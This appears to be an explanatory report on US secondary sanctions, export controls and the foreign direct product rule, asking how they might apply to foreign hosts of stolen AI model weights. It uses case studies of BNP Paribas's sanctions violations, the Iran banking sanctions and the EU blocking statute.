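# Secondary sanctions and the foreign direct product rule against third-country hosts of stolen AI models

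## How US law reaches companies outside the United States

The United States uses secondary sanctions and the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) to put pressure on foreign companies that do business with its adversaries. Under secondary sanctions, such a company risks losing access to American banks and customers. The FDPR applies US export law to goods made in foreign factories with American technology, software or equipment. US officials have used these tools mostly against trade in oil, weapons and microchips. A newer question is whether they would also work against a foreign company that stores or runs an AI model stolen from an American developer.

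Suppose a thief copies the weights of a leading AI model from a laboratory in California. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. The thief moves the copy to a data center in a third country, neither the United States nor the thief's own, and runs the model there for its own research or for paying users.

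Several businesses make this possible, perhaps without knowing it. The data center's owner provides the building, electricity and cooling. A cloud operator, which may be the same firm, runs the servers and rents them out. A supplier sold the AI chips in those servers, and a bank handles the thief's rent and the users' fees. Each is a third-country enabler, a company outside both the United States and the target state whose services help the target.

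### Storing, running and selling access

Which US rules apply depends on what the host does with the model. If the host stores the weights, it is unsettled how far export law covers them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports with both civilian and military uses, removed its special classification for model weights in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

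A host with a strong legal defense for holding the model file may still have a weak one for the chips it needs to run the model. Advanced AI chips are physical goods that are sold and shipped, and many remain subject to US export rules wherever they are. BIS classifies them partly by total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power based on operations per second, weighted by the bit length of the numbers involved.

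Selling access to a model through remote inference does not move its weights. The customer sends requests to a model on someone else's computers and gets answers back. (The customer may then train its own model on those answers. This process, called distillation, copies capability without copying weights.) Export controls developed around shipments, and remote inference involves none. BIS (2026) presented its November 2026 rule as a way to bring remote access to chips into line with the controls on shipping them. The rule's application depends on who gets the computing power, not on whose model the chips are running. It focuses on companies with headquarters in Country Group D:5, the list of arms-embargoed countries that includes China.

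### Sanctions

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers US sanctions. Most of its programmes rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), according to OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026). The 1977 act lets a president declare a national emergency over a foreign threat, then freeze property and forbid transactions by order. Congress does not have to vote on each order, so a bank in Ohio may have to freeze an arms dealer's account on the same day the president signs an order naming the dealer.

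Primary sanctions are prohibitions that bind US persons, meaning citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, anyone in the United States, and American companies, including their foreign branches. For example, a Chicago insurer violates them if it covers a cargo for the North Korean government. They also bind foreigners whose dealings pass through the United States, because a foreigner may not cause a US person to commit a violation, even if the US person does so unwittingly. A foreign company that pays in dollars for sanctioned business usually causes such a violation, because the payment goes through an American bank.

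The *Tri-Seal Compliance Note* (2024), from the U.S. Departments of Commerce, the Treasury, and Justice, gives examples of ordinary business conduct that led to sanctions penalties. Toll Holdings, an Australian freight company, agreed in 2022 to pay about $6.1 million over 2,958 apparent violations, after it sent or received payments through the US financial system for shipments involving North Korea, Iran and Syria. Swedbank's Latvian subsidiary paid about $3.4 million in 2023 because a customer had logged in to its online banking from a sanctioned area and sent money through American banks. Civil liability can be strict, so OFAC need not show that the company knew of the violation. Willful violations are crimes punishable by up to 20 years in prison. A data center that accepted rent in dollars from a sanctioned thief would be in roughly the same legal position as Toll.

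Blocking is the most severe of the common sanctions. OFAC adds a person to its list of Specially Designated Nationals (the SDN List), and US persons must then freeze any of that person's property they hold and stop dealing with them. A blocked shipowner with two million dollars in a Miami bank still owns the money but cannot withdraw it. Blocking also applies to any company at least half owned by blocked persons, even if the company itself is not listed.

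A narrower measure, cutting off a foreign bank's correspondent account, can hurt the bank nearly as much. This is an account at a US bank through which the foreign bank normally makes dollar payments. When a furniture importer in Istanbul owes dollars to a factory in Vietnam, the importer's bank pays through its correspondent in New York. Without that account, the bank would lose most of its dollar business.

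Secondary sanctions penalise foreign persons for dealings that have no US connection. Suppose the Istanbul bank handles a payment in euros for a blocked Russian arms plant. The payment involves no Americans or dollars, and the bank has broken no US prohibition. If the sanctions programme provides for it, OFAC can still tell American banks to close the correspondent account, or block the Istanbul bank itself.

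OFAC says secondary sanctions were historically limited to a few programmes, such as Iran's, but have become more common. It also says most programmes have always allowed it to sanction foreigners who give "material support" to a sanctioned person, even if the programme does not mention secondary sanctions. If the Treasury had already blocked the thief of an AI model, a hosting company that kept renting it servers would therefore risk being sanctioned too, under existing law. The material support provision would not apply if nobody had identified the thief, because there would be no sanctioned person to support.

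The United States targets third countries to prevent what sanctions lawyers call backfilling, in which American firms leave a market, foreign competitors take over their customers, and the target hardly notices. *Secondary Sanctions* (Ruys and Ryngaert, 2020) describes secondary sanctions as a way to stop this. It also uses the term more broadly than American lawyers do, to include fines on dollar payments, because the link to the United States is so thin that the fines in effect regulate trade between foreigners. That is probably right about the effect. The American distinction still matters, because a fine punishes a past breach while exclusion takes away future business, and one can threaten a company far more than the other.

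### Export controls

Export controls attach to goods, an approach the Departments of Commerce, the Treasury, and Justice summarize as "the law follows the goods." BIS enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under a 2018 statute separate from IEEPA.

Whether US export rules cover an item abroad depends on whether it is "subject to the EAR". BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the regulations, covers all items inside the United States, all US-origin items wherever they are, and some foreign-made items. A pump made in a Texas factory is still subject to the EAR after ten years in a warehouse in Nairobi. Before each sale, its owner must check whether the sale needs a licence, which depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what.

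A reexport is the shipment of such an item from one foreign country to another. A dealer in Dubai who sends the Texas pump on to Iran needs American permission. A transfer to a new user inside the same country can also need a licence, so the rule can cover servers that change hands without being moved.

The de minimis rule exempts foreign-made products from the EAR if controlled US content makes up only a small share of their value. The threshold is 25 percent for most destinations and 10 percent for a few embargoed or terrorism-listed countries. A German machine worth €100,000 with €20,000 of controlled American components is therefore subject to the EAR if it is shipped to Iran, but not if it is shipped to Brazil. For certain sensitive items, BIS has set no threshold, so any controlled US content brings the product under the EAR.

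The FDPR goes further because it can apply to a product with no American parts, based on how the product was made. A chip from a plant in Taiwan can be subject to the EAR because American machines etched it, even if it never enters the United States and no American is involved in the sale. The rule has more than a dozen versions, each covering specified products tied to certain destinations, buyers or uses. The tests are intricate, and BIS rewrote them in 2020 to target the Chinese company Huawei. The rule reaches very widely because nearly all chip plants use some American equipment. The Departments of Commerce, the Treasury, and Justice conclude that any semiconductor, wherever it was made, may therefore be off limits to Russia.

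BIS also restricts particular customers through its Entity List, which names foreign parties to whom nobody may send specified items subject to the EAR without a licence. A wholesaler in Kuala Lumpur needs a licence to sell an American server to a listed company in the same city. Liability is strict, as the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) notes in *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects*, so a wholesaler that sells without a licence is liable even if it forgot to check the list.

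Of these rules, General Prohibition 10 in BIS's *Part 736* comes closest to describing what a hosting company does. It forbids anyone to "store", "use", "finance" or "otherwise service" an item subject to the EAR with knowledge that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. For example, a mechanic breaks the law by servicing, without BIS's authorization, any plane on BIS's published list of aircraft that flew to Russia in breach of US controls. The list includes some European Airbuses with more than 25 percent American content.

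The prohibition's weak point is that it requires knowledge, but the EAR defines knowledge broadly, to include reason to know and awareness of a high probability. In July 2025 BIS used this definition in a settlement that cost an exporter $140 million. Morgan Lewis warns that the prohibition can catch people who do not think of themselves as exporters, such as a bank that lends against a customer's unpaid invoices. The firm also describes May 2025 guidance in which BIS warned that merely using certain advanced Chinese-designed chips could bring penalties, because it was highly probable that their design or production had required a US licence.

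A company hosting stolen weights would argue that the weights are not subject to the EAR, or that it had no reason to suspect a theft. Both arguments might succeed, but they would not help much if the chips running the model had also reached the data center through a false customs declaration.

BIS cannot easily collect a fine from a company with no assets in the United States, but it can issue a denial order, which cuts the company off from items subject to the EAR. In June 2023 it issued one against the Aratos Group, a network of defence firms in the Netherlands and Greece that it accused of buying for Russian intelligence. For a data center that needs replacement chips every few years, such an order would work much like a secondary sanction, though the legal theory is quite different.

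### The dispute over jurisdiction

The United States' right to regulate foreign companies in these ways has long been disputed. Voetelink (2022) judges that no state has been more active in applying export controls to foreigners abroad. Customary international law, the rules that arise from what states do and accept as binding, requires a substantial connection between a state and the conduct it regulates, and the dispute is over what counts as a substantial connection.

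The least controversial basis for jurisdiction is territory, meaning that the conduct happened inside the state's borders. The United States treats a dollar payment through New York as conduct on its territory. When the payer, payee and goods are all foreign, Ruys and Ryngaert call this link incidental and doubt that it is enough for jurisdiction.

Nationality is another possible basis for jurisdiction, since a state may regulate its own citizens and companies abroad. US regulators have stretched this principle to cover foreign subsidiaries of American firms, and their reexport rules treat goods as if they too had a nationality. The European Communities rejected this in 1982, when the Reagan administration barred the reexport of American parts to the Soviet Union, disrupting European work on a gas pipeline. Ruys and Ryngaert side with the Europeans, arguing that an item loses its link to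 American territory once it has left the United States and become part of a foreign product.

Under the effects doctrine, a state may regulate conduct abroad that does substantial harm at home. Viterbo (2019) observes that states often use the doctrine, along with a related principle about protecting national security, to justify jurisdiction that would otherwise be unlawful, and that the doctrine's standing in customary law is debatable. It looks stronger for a stolen American model than it did for the pipeline, because the copying happened on a computer in the United States and the developer's loss falls there. This is a good argument for prosecuting the thief, but a weaker one for fining a company that rented out servers afterwards.

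One argument does not depend on any of these connections. A foreign company has no general right to American customers or bank accounts, so the United States may deny it access to them because of what it did elsewhere. Ruys and Ryngaert (2020) accept this for most measures that only restrict access, unless a treaty provides otherwise. They compare such measures to a port turning away ships that fished illegally on the high seas. They also note that the United States passed laws against the Arab League's boycott of companies trading with Israel but never called the boycott a breach of international law. The point is not settled, and Ruys, Ryngaert and Rodríguez Silvestre report in *Secondary Sanctions, Access Restrictions and Customary International Law* (2024) that the debate has intensified. But if the 2020 view is right, then oddly, closing a bank's correspondent account, which can cripple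 the bank, has a firmer legal basis than imposing a fine it could easily pay.

The US government maintains that it has a sufficient link to any foreigner it punishes, because the foreigner used an American bank or handled an item that US rules still cover. The Departments of Commerce, the Treasury, and Justice write that BIS enforces its rules "regardless of where the offending party is located." The government views excluding a foreigner from the US market as an instruction to Americans about whom they may deal with.

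European governments answer that they, not Washington, decide whom their companies may trade with. The EU's Blocking Statute of 1996 forbids European firms to comply with certain US sanctions and describes those sanctions as violations of international law. Yet when American regulators fined European banks, governments tended to complain more about the size of the fine than about US jurisdiction, and Ruys and Ryngaert found officials in Europe who did not think those sanctions violated international law.

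China objects more broadly, to unilateral sanctions as such. Ruys and Ryngaert list China, Russia and the Non-Aligned Movement among those that contest even primary sanctions as coercion, citing a joint Chinese-Russian declaration on international law from June 2016. The Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization (AALCO), an intergovernmental body, has called unilateral and secondary sanctions extraterritorial on their face and contrary to established principles of jurisdiction.

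Companies mostly act on what they stand to lose, without waiting for lawyers to settle this question, so it makes sense to ask in each case what the target needed from the United States. A bank with a large dollar business needs a great deal, and may drop lawful customers to be safe. A firm with few American ties will feel little effect from even the harshest access restrictions, as Ruys and Ryngaert concede. A data center could be in either position, because it may pay its staff and suppliers in local currency and still depend on American chips.

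US officials can punish only the hosts they find, so enforcement also depends on how visible the conduct is. Dollar payments leave records at American banks, and a tanker or a pipe-laying ship is hard to hide. A file of stolen weights on a rented server looks like any other large file, and whoever has it can copy it in an afternoon.

Allied governments can share evidence, pass matching rules and send their own inspectors into buildings that American officials cannot enter. They can also refuse to cooperate, which has worked before. President Reagan lifted the Soviet gas pipeline sanctions in November 1982, less than five months after extending them to European companies.

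## BNP Paribas and jurisdiction through dollar payments

In June 2014 BNP Paribas, France's largest bank, admitted moving money through the United States for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba, and agreed to pay about $8.97 billion. The clients were not American, and employees in Geneva and Paris had arranged most of the payments, but U.S. prosecutors could charge the bank because the payments were in dollars and went through New York.

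### The route of a dollar payment

Suppose that in 2005, during the US embargo on Sudan, a trading company in Khartoum owes $1 million to a sugar exporter in Dubai. The Khartoum company's bank keeps a dollar account at BNP's Swiss subsidiary, BNP Geneva. The payment takes five steps.

1. The Khartoum bank asks BNP Geneva to pay, and BNP Geneva deducts $1 million from the Khartoum bank's balance.
2. BNP Geneva sends a payment message to its correspondent, BNP's branch in New York, where it has a dollar account of its own.
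3. The New York branch deducts $1 million from that account and passes it to a second New York bank, the correspondent of the exporter's bank in Dubai.
4. The second New York bank adds the money to the Dubai bank's balance.
5. The Dubai bank credits the exporter.

US jurisdiction attaches at steps 3 and 4, when two banks in New York change their books. US sanctions bind every bank operating there, including the branch of a French one. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, the account of the scheme that BNP signed in 2014, the Sudan rules prohibited the export of services, including financial services, from the United States to Sudan without a licence. Prosecutors therefore treat the work of the two New York banks as an export to Sudan because it served the Khartoum bank, even though the money ended up in Dubai.

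The currency alone does not create jurisdiction. If the exporter had also banked at BNP Geneva, the bank could have moved the $1 million between two accounts on its own books without involving an American bank. The Justice Department accepts this in describing one of BNP's Cuban schemes. BNP and a Cuban borrower both had accounts at another French bank, so the borrower's dollar payment into BNP's account there needed no clearing, the settlement of a payment between banks. BNP then moved the money to itself, which required clearing in New York, and credited the borrower. BNP left Cuba out of the message for the transfer through New York, the only step that American banks would see.

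Some Iranian dollar payments through New York were legal until November 2008. A rule known as the U-turn exemption let American banks pass them along if they went from one foreign, non-Iranian bank to another. There was no such exemption for Sudan or Cuba.

### How BNP hid its clients

American banks use software to check incoming payment messages for the names of embargoed countries and blocked persons, so BNP's employees left those names out. Until 2004 the bank's written policy was never to name Sudanese parties in messages to American banks. One Sudanese client asked BNP to send $900,000 "without mentioning our name". Employees stamped such orders with a warning about the US embargo.

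BNP Geneva also used what its staff called satellite banks, which were neither Sudanese nor American. A Sudanese bank moved dollars to a satellite bank's account inside BNP Geneva, and the satellite bank then paid the real recipient through New York under its own name. The two banks often waited a day or two between the transfers so that nobody in the United States could match one transfer to the other. A compliance officer in Geneva counted nine Arab banks whose accounts there served only to clear dollars for Sudanese banks.

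By 2006 BNP Geneva managed letters of credit for about a quarter of Sudan's exports and a fifth of its imports. A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay a seller once the goods have shipped.

Some employees later said they had not thought US sanctions applied to foreign banks. An American law firm gave them some support in October 2004, when it advised that the sanctions covered all dollar payments cleared in the United States, but that BNP itself might escape penalties if it used an American bank it did not own. BNP had by then decided to route most of its Sudanese payments through such a bank. The firm withdrew its advice about penalties in 2006, and a second firm warned of criminal liability. In July of that year BNP told all its branches that foreign banks had to take US sanctions into account when they paid in dollars, but it continued the Sudanese payments for almost another year.

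Warnings from its own staff and the punishment of a competitor did not stop BNP. In September 2005 compliance officers took their objections to senior executives, one of whom dismissed them and asked that nobody take minutes. That December, US regulators fined the Dutch bank ABN AMRO $80 million for similar conduct, and a BNP compliance officer wrote a memo about the risk. In May 2007 OFAC officials raised Sudan directly in a meeting with the bank, which led BNP to decide the next month to end its dollar business with the country. Payments for a Dubai company under Iranian control continued until November 2012, nearly three years after prosecutors had first contacted the bank.

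### The guilty plea and the $8.97 billion

BNP pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate IEEPA and the older statute behind the Cuban embargo. It was the first global bank to plead guilty to large-scale, systematic sanctions violations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $8.9 Billion*. The bank agreed to pay $8.9736 billion, made up of a forfeiture of $8.8336 billion and a fine of $140 million.

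The forfeiture equals the face value of the payments that prosecutors said BNP had made willfully, not the bank's earnings on them. These payments came to about $6.4 billion for Sudan, $1.747 billion for Cuba and $687 million for Iran. For Sudan, prosecutors counted only payments after July 2006, when the bank had acknowledged in writing that the sanctions applied to it, and for Cuba only those after the legal opinion of October 2004. A bank usually keeps only a small fraction of what it transfers, so a penalty on this scale can be many times the profit from the business.

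Several agencies shared the total, which included $2.2434 billion for New York State's Department of Financial Services and $508 million for the Federal Reserve. OFAC set its own penalty at $963,619,900 but treated BNP's payments to the other agencies as satisfying it.

The state regulator defined the misconduct much more broadly than the federal prosecutors did. *BNP Paribas pays $8.9bn, senior staff exit over US sanctions breaches*, an article in the trade journal *Money Laundering Bulletin*, puts the disguised transactions at more than $190 billion. Export Law Blog objected that $160 billion of the regulator's count came from Iranian customers. The U-turn exemption, which allowed many Iranian payments under federal law until late 2008, probably explains much of the gap.

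BNP also agreed to part with 13 employees, including its chief operating officer, and to temporary limits on its dollar clearing. For one year from January 2015, it could not clear dollars through its New York branch for the business lines most involved, chiefly oil and gas finance. For two years, it could not clear dollars in New York or London for banks outside its own group. These limits were narrow compared with revoking the New York branch's licence, which the New York Department of Financial Services (2014) issues. A bank that loses such a licence loses its direct access to the dollar system. In August 2012, the department threatened to revoke the licence of Standard Chartered, a British bank, which settled for $340 million about a week later.

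Other European banks paid much less than BNP. HSBC's 2012 settlement, which also covered failures to stop money laundering, included $375 million for OFAC, according to the legal news site JD Supra. In a deferred prosecution, the government files charges but drops them if the bank meets its conditions for a set period.

| Bank | Year | Total paid | Sanctioned countries | Criminal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
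| HSBC | 2012 | $1.9 billion | Iran, Sudan, Cuba, Libya, Myanmar | Deferred prosecution |
| BNP Paribas | 2014 | $8.97 billion | Sudan, Cuba, Iran | Guilty plea |
| Standard Chartered | 2019 | About $1.1 billion, including a British fine | Mainly Iran | Extended deferred prosecution |
| UniCredit | 2019 | About $1.3 billion | Mainly Iran | Guilty plea by its German subsidiary |

US officials said BNP's penalty reflected how long the misconduct had lasted and how poorly the bank had cooperated. BNP began an internal investigation in early 2010 but did not hand over meaningful records from Geneva until May 2013, and much of the text was blacked out because of Swiss bank secrecy law. The Justice Department said the delay had hurt its chances of charging the individuals and satellite banks involved. So although the payments had left records in New York, investigators needed files from Switzerland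 to show who was behind them.

### France's objection

According to Bloomberg's *BNP Paribas to Pay $8.97 Billion in U.S. Sanctions Plea Deal*, the case reached the highest levels of French and American diplomacy. President François Hollande wrote to President Barack Obama in April 2014 that the penalty under discussion was disproportionate. His foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, suggested that the penalty could damage talks on a transatlantic trade agreement. In June, Obama replied at a press conference in Brussels that American presidents do not interfere in prosecutions.

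The reply left France with little to negotiate over, and BNP Paribas pleaded guilty within the month. France had complained mainly about the size of the penalty, which fits the pattern Ruys and Ryngaert found among European governments. Afterwards the finance minister, Michel Sapin, asked why Europeans sold aircraft to one another in dollars. That question was more useful to France, because this kind of jurisdiction depends on companies choosing to pay through New York.

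### Why banks refused lawful business

The Manhattan district attorney, Cyrus Vance, said in 2014 that BNP was the seventh large international bank his office had pursued for sanctions violations since 2009. He credited the cases with fundamentally changing how all banks did business and with increasing vigilance worldwide. A vigilant bank will also turn away customers it could lawfully serve.

A bank may earn a few thousand dollars on a $1 million transfer. If the transfer turns out to have served a blocked company, the bank could lose the whole million and face years of investigation. Checking who ultimately owns a customer's customer is expensive, and an honest mistake may be no defense, so it is usually cheaper to refuse a small account from a risky country.

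For example, in February 2008 BNP prohibited all new business with Cuba, although US law did not stop a French bank from lending euros to Cubans without involving Americans. BNP did not enforce the ban very well, and in late 2009 an employee was still planning new financing for a Cuban client. The screening software can also stop lawful business. Some BNP employees told investigators they had left out Cuban names because American banks would probably have stopped the payments even if they were lawful. This explanation was self-serving, but it is a plausible description of how such filters work.

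Official encouragement does not easily reverse this caution. In May 2016, after a nuclear agreement had eased many sanctions on Iran, Secretary of State John Kerry urged European bankers to do the business there that was now legal. HSBC's chief legal officer, Stuart Levey, who had once run sanctions work at the Treasury, replied in the *Wall Street Journal* that HSBC had no intention of doing so.

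A bank that heard a data center operator was running a stolen model might likewise close the operator's account without waiting for OFAC to list anyone. But the bank would have to hear about it first, and a monthly payment for server rental doesn't show what the servers are running.

### Companies that are not banks

In October 2007, Congress amended IEEPA to ban causing a violation, so a company that is not a bank can be liable for what its banks do on its behalf.

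OFAC used this theory in 2017 against CSE Global, a technology company in Singapore. Its subsidiary CSE TransTel had contracts to install telecommunications equipment for energy projects in Iran. TransTel had promised its Singapore bank in writing that it would not route Iranian business through its accounts, but in 2012 and 2013 it made 104 dollar transfers from those accounts, worth more than $11 million, to suppliers on the Iranian projects. None of the payment messages mentioned Iran. OFAC concluded that TransTel had caused the banks handling the money to export financial services from the United States to Iran, and the companies settled for about $12 million.

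The Toll Holdings settlement rested on the same theory. The US government has also put Huawei on trial in New York on criminal charges that include sanctions violations and lying to banks, as Law360's *NY Huawei Case Roars To Life With Historic Corp. RICO Trial* reports.

A data center operator in Malaysia that billed a blocked company in dollars would run the same risk. The charge would depend on whether OFAC had blocked the customer or the United States had embargoed its country, not on whether the model was stolen. A North Korean state hacking group would therefore meet the test, but an unlisted Chinese start-up would not. The operator could also avoid clearing payments through New York by billing in ringgit, much as some buyers of Iranian oil pay in yuan.

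### The verdict for Sudanese refugees

BNP also faced civil liability over Sudan after its guilty plea. On October 17, 2025, a federal jury in Manhattan found the bank liable to three Sudanese refugees, now US citizens, for helping Sudan's government commit atrocities. Fortune (2025) reported that the jurors awarded them between $6.7 million and $7.3 million each, or about $20.75 million in total.

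The plaintiffs needed a different law from the one prosecutors had used, because breaking US sanctions does not generally give victims a right to damages, according to the law firm Steptoe. The court applied Swiss law because BNP's Geneva office had handled the transactions, according to *Kashef v. BNP Paribas* (Hon, 2026). The bank argues that the transactions were legal where they took place. Swiss and European sanctions banned military supplies to Sudan but allowed ordinary trade in goods such as oil, cotton and grain, according to BNP Paribas' *Sudan Litigation* (2025), and the bank complains that the judge kept this evidence from the jury. The bank also denies that its services caused the plaintiffs' injuries.

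Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to set the verdict aside in January 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *BNP Paribas Loses Bid to Throw Out $21 Million Sudan Verdict* (2026) reported, and the bank appealed the next month. The $21 million is trivial for BNP, but the plaintiffs' lawyers say the verdict opens the way for claims by more than 20,000 other refugees in the United States, according to Reuters' *US jury finds BNP Paribas enabled Sudanese atrocities* (2025). BNP replies that the jury decided only three individual claims. Hellerstein has put thousands of other claims on hold during the appeal.

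In May 2026 the Swiss and US governments filed briefs supporting the bank. Switzerland has argued that liability for conduct that was legal on its territory would offend its sovereignty. Foreign governments raise a similar objection to American sanctions. The appeal was still pending on August 30, 2026, when BNP Paribas' *Litige Soudan* (2026) announced that the bank would soon file its reply.

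## Iran, the threat to foreign banks and Europe's blocking law

Prosecutors would have had no case against BNP Paribas if the bank had handled the same business in euros, outside the United States. Congress closed this gap for Iran with two laws, passed in 2010 and 2011, that let the Treasury cut off a foreign bank's accounts in the United States because of business the bank did elsewhere, in any currency.

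Congress had already tried a similar approach in the Iran Sanctions Act of 1996, which required the president to penalise foreign companies that invested $20 million or more in Iran's oil and gas. European governments objected, and in 1998 the Clinton administration waived the penalties for the French oil company Total. The newer laws targeted banks, which oil companies need to get paid.

### Which dealings put a bank at risk

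Section 104 of the Comprehensive Iran Sanctions, Accountability, and Divestment Act of 2010 (CISADA) applies to foreign financial institutions, which include banks, securities brokers, currency exchanges and gold dealers. Such a firm risks losing its US accounts if it knowingly facilitates a significant transaction for Iran's Revolutionary Guard, a military force with large business interests, or for an Iranian bank that OFAC has blocked over weapons proliferation or terrorism.

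The Treasury's *Iranian Financial Sanctions Regulations* (eCFR, 2012) define "knowingly" to include cases where the bank should have known. A bank in Istanbul therefore can't defend itself by saying it never asked who owned its customer if an ordinary check would have revealed the owner.

"Significant" has no dollar threshold. The Treasury secretary may consider the size and frequency of the transactions, whether managers approved them, whether they formed a pattern, and how much they helped Iran. Keeping an account for a blocked Iranian bank also counts for more than handling a payment that reached that bank through two other banks. The US Treasury's February 2012 fact sheet, *Treasury Amends Iranian Financial Sanctions Regulations*, adds deceptive practices to these factors. A bank cannot use them to work out a safe amount. For example, a €50,000 payment might be significant if it was the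 tenth that month and a director had approved them all.

If the secretary finds a violation, American banks must either close the foreign bank's correspondent accounts or restrict them, for example by allowing only personal remittances, capping the amounts, or approving every payment in advance. The foreign bank pays no fine and could keep its Iranian customers if it accepted having no direct access to dollars.

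Section 1245 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2012, which President Obama signed in December 2011, extended the threat to significant dealings with the Central Bank of Iran. This was a much bigger step because Iran received most of its oil income through the central bank. The sanctions covered private banks' non-oil business from February 29, 2012, and oil purchases from June 28. Foreign central banks faced them only for oil transactions. Congress exempted sales of food, medicine and medical devices.

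### Exceptions for countries that bought less oil

If all of Iran's customers had stopped buying at once, oil prices might have jumped, and Iran could have earned as much while selling less. Congress therefore allowed the oil sanctions to apply only if the president found, every 180 days, that other producers could supply enough.

The law also exempted a country's banks if the country had "significantly reduced" its purchases of Iranian crude, but it set no percentage. The State Department looked at how much a country had cut and whether it had cancelled future deliveries, according to *U.S. and International Sanctions Have Adversely Affected the Iranian Economy* (2013), a study by GAO, Congress's audit agency. Each exception lasted 180 days, so a country had to keep cutting its purchases to renew it, unless they had already reached zero. By December 2012 the secretary of state had granted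 exceptions to 20 countries, including China, India, Japan, South Korea and ten members of the EU.

From February 2013, the exceptions also limited how Iran could use its oil money. Suppose an Indian refinery owed Iran $50 million for a cargo of crude. Its bank had to put the money into an account in India, and Iran could spend it only on Indian goods, or on food and medicine from any country. Iran could not bring the money home or move it to a third country. India thus kept some of its oil supply, and its exporters gained sales because Iran had few other ways to spend the money.

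### The effect on banks and oil exports

Cohen (2013), in *Iran Sanctions*, Senate testimony by the Treasury official in charge of the policy, said that the mere threat of sanctions under CISADA had driven the overwhelming majority of banks away from Iran's blocked banks. By then the Treasury had used CISADA against only two foreign banks, China's Bank of Kunlun and Iraq's Elaf Islamic Bank. Elaf froze an Iranian bank's accounts and reduced its other Iranian business, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions on it after about ten months.

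Cohen was describing his own department's success, but financial institutions told GAO much the same. Many foreign banks were refusing Iranian customers even when it was unclear whether the transactions would trigger sanctions.

Iran's oil exports fell by half. The figures below come from the US Energy Information Administration's *Under sanctions, Iran's crude oil exports have nearly halved in three years* (2015) and *Report on Iranian Petroleum and Petroleum Products Exports* (2025), and from Peterson and Dunn's *Iran's crude oil production fell to an almost 40-year low in 2020* (2021). The figures for 2020 and 2024 are rougher because tankers carrying Iranian oil often switch off their tracking signals or relabel their cargo.

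| Year | Exports, million barrels a day | Sanctions at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 2.6 | Before the main oil sanctions |
| 2013 | Just under 1.3 | US threat to banks and EU oil embargo |
| 2017 | More than 2.5 | Eased under the nuclear agreement |
| 2020 | Less than 0.4 | US sanctions restored, against EU wishes |
| 2024 | About 1.5 | US sanctions still in force |

European measures account for a large share of the first fall. The EU bought nearly 600,000 barrels a day in 2011, and its embargo took effect in mid-2012. Those purchases equal a little under half of the total drop by 2013. The EU also barred its insurers from covering ships that carried Iranian oil. European firms insured about 95% of the world's tankers, as EIA noted, so the ban made it harder for Asian refineries to take delivery. The EU also forced SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between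 banks, to disconnect the Iranian banks on the EU's list.

It is hard to say how much the US laws would have achieved without this help. GAO mostly did not try to separate the effects, because so many measures were introduced around the same time. Japan's purchases fell 40% in 2012, according to Rhodium Group's *Iran Sanctions*, but Japanese companies faced both the American threat to their banks and the European insurance ban.

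### The American withdrawal in 2018

Events in 2018 came closer to testing the US threat by itself. In 2015 Iran had agreed with the United States, China, Russia, France, Germany and Britain to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. In May 2018 President Donald Trump withdrew from the agreement and gave foreign companies until November 4, at the latest, to end business covered by the restored sanctions. The European governments wanted to keep the agreement and urged their companies to continue trading with Iran.

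EIA (2018) reported that buyers in France and South Korea stopped taking Iranian crude in July, four months before the deadline. Some other importers continued under temporary US waivers, which expired in May 2019. Iran's exports averaged about 700,000 barrels a day in 2019 and fell below 400,000 in 2020. The pandemic reduced demand for oil in 2020, but it can't explain the fall in 2019.

The United States cut Iran's oil exports more when its allies objected than when they helped, probably in part because banks had seen competitors pay billions in penalties between the two campaigns. The effect was less durable in China, which took nearly all of Iran's oil exports in 2024. Iran's sales to all other countries fell from about 1.4 million barrels a day in 2018 to 40,000 in 2024.

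### The EU blocking statute

The EU's main legal response was its 1996 blocking statute, which it had adopted after Congress passed laws against foreign companies that did certain business with Cuba, Iran and Libya. The statute had seen little use. In June 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, updated the statute's annex, which lists the foreign laws it covers, and the change took effect that August.

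The blocking statute applies only to the US laws listed in its annex. These are the main statutes on trade with Cuba, four statutes on Iran, including the Iran Sanctions Act and the 2012 defense act, and the Treasury regulations that implement the two embargoes.

Europe's blocking law binds EU residents and companies incorporated in the EU, including the European subsidiaries of American firms. They may not comply with the foreign laws it lists, whether directly, through a subsidiary or by deliberately failing to act. Courts in the EU may not enforce foreign judgments based on those laws, and a company that loses money because of them can sue whoever caused the loss. If a Dutch supplier cancelled a Danish firm's order because of the US sanctions on Iran, the Danish firm could in principle recover its losses from the supplier in a European court.

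A company can ask the Commission for permission to comply with the American law if not complying would seriously harm it. If it complies without permission, it faces penalties that vary by member state. The Palestinian rights group Al-Haq, which wants the EU to use the statute more, concedes in *Defending Justice* (2025) that there has been little enforcement and that member states have taken different approaches.

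The statute also lets companies leave Iran because the business is unprofitable or too risky, since it does not require anyone to trade there. Many companies could truthfully give those reasons in 2018, because American sanctions had created both problems.

### Why large European companies left

In 2017 Total signed a contract to develop part of South Pars, an enormous gas field in the Persian Gulf. In May 2018 it said it would have to withdraw unless the US government granted it a waiver, as it had 20 years earlier. Total said that American banks took part in more than 90% of its financing, American investors held more than 30% of its shares, and it had over $10 billion invested in the United States. It had spent less than €40 million on the Iranian project. The US government did not grant the waiver, and Total had left by August.

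The carmaker PSA, which owned Peugeot, had less to lose. It sold more than 400,000 vehicles in Iran in 2017 and no cars in the United States, but it too suspended its Iranian joint ventures in June 2018. It was then planning a return to the American market. Airbus had agreed to sell about 100 aircraft to Iran's national airline but delivered only three. The planes contained enough American parts to need a US licence, which the Treasury revoked.

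Even the EU's own development lender, the European Investment Bank, would not lend in Iran. The Commission cleared the way for it to do so, but the bank raised money from American investors and said that operating there would endanger its business.

### INSTEX

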